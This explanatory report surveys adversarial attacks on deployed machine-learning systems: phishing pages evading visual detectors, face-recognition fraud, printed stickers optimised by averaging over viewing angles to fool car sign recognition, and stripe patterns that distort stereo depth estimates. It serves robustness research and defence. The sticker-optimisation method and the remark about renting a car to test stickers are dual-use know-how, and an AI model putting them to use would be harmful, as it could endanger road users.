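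This trade-off was severe for BaRT. With ten groups of transformations, its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures was about 48%, more than 40 points below normal. Against most of the attackers who had less than the full training set, BaRT did worse than no defence.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), described earlier, also tests attackers with partial knowledge. Attacks built on a different diffusion purifier often fooled DiffPure, but those built on a blurring filter rarely did. Hiding a defence therefore helps less when the attacker correctly guesses what kind of defence it is.

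### How phishers get past a commercial detector

A phishing page imitates a well-known website to steal passwords or other private data. Draganovic and colleagues describe a commercial detector that compares a picture of each page with the real pages of many brands. It treats a page as phishing if the page closely resembles a brand's page but doesn't belong to that brand, and as harmless if it resembles none of them. Human analysts review the pages in between, which users can still see in the meantime.

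Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages that a commercial detector had been unsure about and, according to Vassilev and colleagues, found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such samples. Phishers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues report about 9,000 uncertain samples for July 2022, so the 4,600 may be a subset. Most of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training data.

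This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that phishers don't use optimisation, because the study covered only pages that the detector rated as uncertain. A well-optimised page would probably get a low resemblance score, pass as harmless and never reach an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incidents involving gradient-based adversarial examples. They acknowledge that they cannot prove real attackers never compute gradients.

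Nothing in these cases suggests that the phishers had access to the model. They evaded one component, the visual detector, but still had to deceive the person looking at the page. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had evaded a detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised other pages as fake.

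Ji et al. (2024) tested six visual detectors on more than 450,000 real phishing sites and found that the detectors performed 20.7% worse than on their designers' own data. They also made over 7,000 altered pages using 14 kinds of visible change, which especially weakened detectors that rely on logos. A phisher doesn't need to hide such changes, because a customer may not care that a familiar logo has different lettering.

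### Why simple methods are often enough

Spammers have long used such methods. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) cites earlier work on spammers who misspelled the words that filters look for. The paper calls for security researchers to justify their definition of an adversarial example with at least one real system.

Fraudsters have used equally simple methods against face recognition. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for US state workforce agencies. People wore masks or submitted deepfakes or pictures of someone else. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. In his case the whole identity check failed, not just the face-recognition model.

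A 2021 contest suggests that human skill can replace a sophisticated search. Teams had to get phishing pages past black-box detectors with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team submitted a solution first and the winners submitted last. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts are a poor measure of cost because they leave out the attacker's time. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, and only three gave a cost in money.

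Deployed systems also have protection outside the model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and the first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries. Its final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so an attacker may not learn which change helped, and most query attacks depend on that feedback.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and argues that defenders can prevent or limit many of them without making the model robust. Measures against evasion include auditing the model's predictions and restricting how people use them. These measures can work even if every adversarial example still fools the model, so testing the model alone will not show their effect.

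### Making a sticker that survives angle and light

Physical attacks are harder than digital ones because the attacker controls an object, not the pixels that reach the model. In slides from a talk, Mathis Hammel shows a digitally altered picture of a stop sign that a network classified as a speed-limit sign with 99.9% confidence. The network classified a smartphone photograph of the same picture as a stop sign with 97.6% confidence. The perturbation also failed when he applied it to the sign in a different pose.

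Attackers can plan for these differences by using Expectation over Transformation, which some evaluators use against random defences. They search for the sticker that solves

maximise 𝔼ₜ[L(t(x + m ⊙ δ), y)],

where m is 1 in the area covered by the sticker and 0 elsewhere, and t is a random change of angle, distance, lighting or camera noise. The size and position of the sticker replace the usual limit on each pixel value. The random draws are now simulated photographs of the sign, and the attacker has to keep to colours that a printer can reproduce.

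Suppose an attacker has to lower the score for "stop" by 1.0. One sticker lowers it by 1.5 from straight ahead but only 0.3 from the left or right. Another lowers it by 1.1 from straight ahead and 1.05 from either side. An attacker who optimised for a single photograph taken from straight ahead would choose the first sticker, which fails from both sides. Averaging over the three views favours the second, which works in all of them. Hammel adds that larger stickers resist camera noise better.

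### Tests on commercial road-sign recognition

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The researchers had no access to the system's internals. They printed altered speed-limit signs, using random image changes to make them robust, and report that the signs consistently fooled the car's recognition system in real driving conditions.

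Later tests suggest that such results do not generalise well. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published sticker attacks on four recent car models sold in the United States. The stickers were meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign from the car. The researchers had no access to the cars' sign-detection models, so they designed the stickers using two public ones, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

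Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. The attacks worked in only two of these combinations (6.7%), compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, did not work on any of the cars.

Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, and both worked in all three runs, which makes the low average less reassuring. An attacker targeting that car model could rent one, try all six combinations of attack and surrogate, and keep one that works, all without access to the system's weights.

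The failures are also weaker evidence than they look, because an attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row one time in eight. The researchers had to rebuild all three attacks because the original code was not public. Their versions did about as well as the originals or better on the surrogate models, so poor reimplementation is unlikely to explain the difference.

Wang and colleagues suggest sign memory as another explanation. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past its position, even if the sign was visible for only one second and then disappeared for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten independent moments and the sticker works 90% of the time at each, the attack succeeds only 35% of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who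 wants the car to detect a false sign. If that attack works 10% of the time at each of the ten moments, it has a 65% chance of working at least once.

When they allowed for this memory, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even in a white-box setting. But memory can't fully explain the results on real cars, because the one car without it resisted all the attacks and the car that was fooled had it. Poor transfer between models probably helps explain why some of the attacks failed.

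Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. In the two successful cases, the whole sign-recognition system therefore failed, not just one model inside it. They did not test whether the car would then drive through a stop sign. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high because it includes all the cars sold by five brands, while they tested only one car model from each of four brands.

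### Stripes that change the apparent distance

An attacker can also target how a vehicle measures distance. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on stereo cameras, which estimate depth by comparing pictures from two nearby lenses. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. The distance is

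Z = f · B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and d is the shift in pixels.

To find the shift, the system has to match each part of one picture with the same part of the other. Repeated stripes make this ambiguous because one stripe looks like the next. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the lenses are 12 centimetres apart. An object 12 metres away then shifts by 10 pixels. If it has stripes that repeat every five pixels, the system may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 15 pixels, which puts the object 8 metres away. A mistake in the other direction would put it 24 metres away.

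The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. This caused a depth estimation error in an autonomous vehicle's perception system, which judged part of the patterned vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The announcement does not specify what an attacker would need to know about the system, or how often the attack works. But the team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, so an attacker may not need to know much about any one of them.

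Their defences target the ambiguity. For conventional algorithms, they added a step that recognises repeated patterns and prevents wrong matches. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, instead of only training them on more examples. They tested these changes in simulations and with a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled site. A reliable fix would be useful even if nobody carried out the attack, because an ordinary fence's stripes can cause the same error.
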